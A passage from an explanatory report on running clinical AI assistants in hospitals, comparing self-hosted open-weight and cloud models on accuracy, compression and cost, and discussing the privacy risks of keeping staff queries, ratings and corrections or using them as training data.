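A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep patient text away from outside companies, but it has to secure those servers, and staff can still misuse the logs. With a contracted cloud model, the text usually goes to the vendor's systems, and the contract limits what the vendor may do with it. Stanford sends all requests through a self-hosted gateway that handles permissions and logging for models from several companies, according to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025). This gives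 the hospital one place to control access.

Open-weight models may be nearly as good as cloud models at finding facts. In Cahoon and colleagues' tests, the best cloud model, Claude Opus 4.7, included 78% of the expected facts when given recent notes. Three open-weight models included about 74%, and one of them has only 27 billion weights. Newer models have since replaced several of these, and the results do not show how the two groups compare on treatment advice.

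Smaller models can run on cheaper hardware, especially if the hospital stores their weights at lower precision. In the Finnish study, storing the weights of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in 4 bits each cut its peak memory use from 61.8 to 20.5 gigabytes, while its accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 94.1%. But using 8 bits, which should preserve more detail, reduced the accuracy of the best Llama model from 95.3% to 65.1%. A hospital therefore needs to test the compressed version it plans to use, not just the original.

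Cloud models are often cheaper at first. ChatEHR's model fees average $0.16 per query and about $1,500 a month, not counting the staff who built and run it. Saint-Luc's server cost $400,000, though the hospital also uses it for billing codes, research and model training. Griot and colleagues estimate that a smaller model could run on equipment costing less than $50,000.

Saint-Luc's users sent 20,225 messages in about five months. At Stanford's average price, these would have cost roughly $3,200. At that rate, fees would take more than 50 years to equal the price of the server, or more than six years to equal that of the cheaper equipment. The comparison is rough, because Stanford often sends longer prompts and the server also needs power and maintenance. Heavier use would favour on-site equipment. For an assistant used as lightly as Saint-Luc's, the main reasons to buy a server are privacy,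 control and other uses for it.

### When logs become training data

Using an assistant creates new information about patients. If Keller's doctor types "Could her bleed be due to drinking?", the log contains a suspicion that may not be in her record. Ratings can contain medical facts too. One comment in the Brussels pilot read "She received cisplatin", which reveals that the patient had chemotherapy. Saved corrections create more copies of a patient's details.

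Deleting all this immediately would protect privacy but make mistakes harder to investigate. Shah and colleagues needed saved conversations to estimate ChatEHR's error rate, and their check sent passages from the records to another model. Users' ratings are not enough, since only about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave any. Griot and colleagues suggest checking samples of conversations or using a second model to look for unsafe answers. Both methods require the hospital to keep some text for a while and decide who may read it.

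A hospital can often use feedback without changing the model's weights. After a complaint about missing pathology results, it can repair the index and delete the comment. It can also add difficult cases to a test set, as Stanford does with clinicians' verdicts on some of its automated tasks, but it must then protect those cases for as long as it keeps them.

Fine-tuning on the logs, or using clinicians' edits for preference training, would put patient information into the weights after all. The hospital would again need a lawful purpose, its own approval, a test for memorisation and a plan for deletion requests. If a vendor keeps the logs, the hospital and vendor also have to settle in the contract whether the vendor may train on them. Stanford's researchers study anonymised logs, but a patient may still be identifiable from a doctor's questions after names are removed, just as they may be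 from a note.

Saint-Luc lists fine-tuning models for particular medical fields among its next steps but does not say what data it would use. A hospital that tells patients its assistant is not trained on their records should decide before launch whether that promise covers the questions, ratings and corrections that staff enter.
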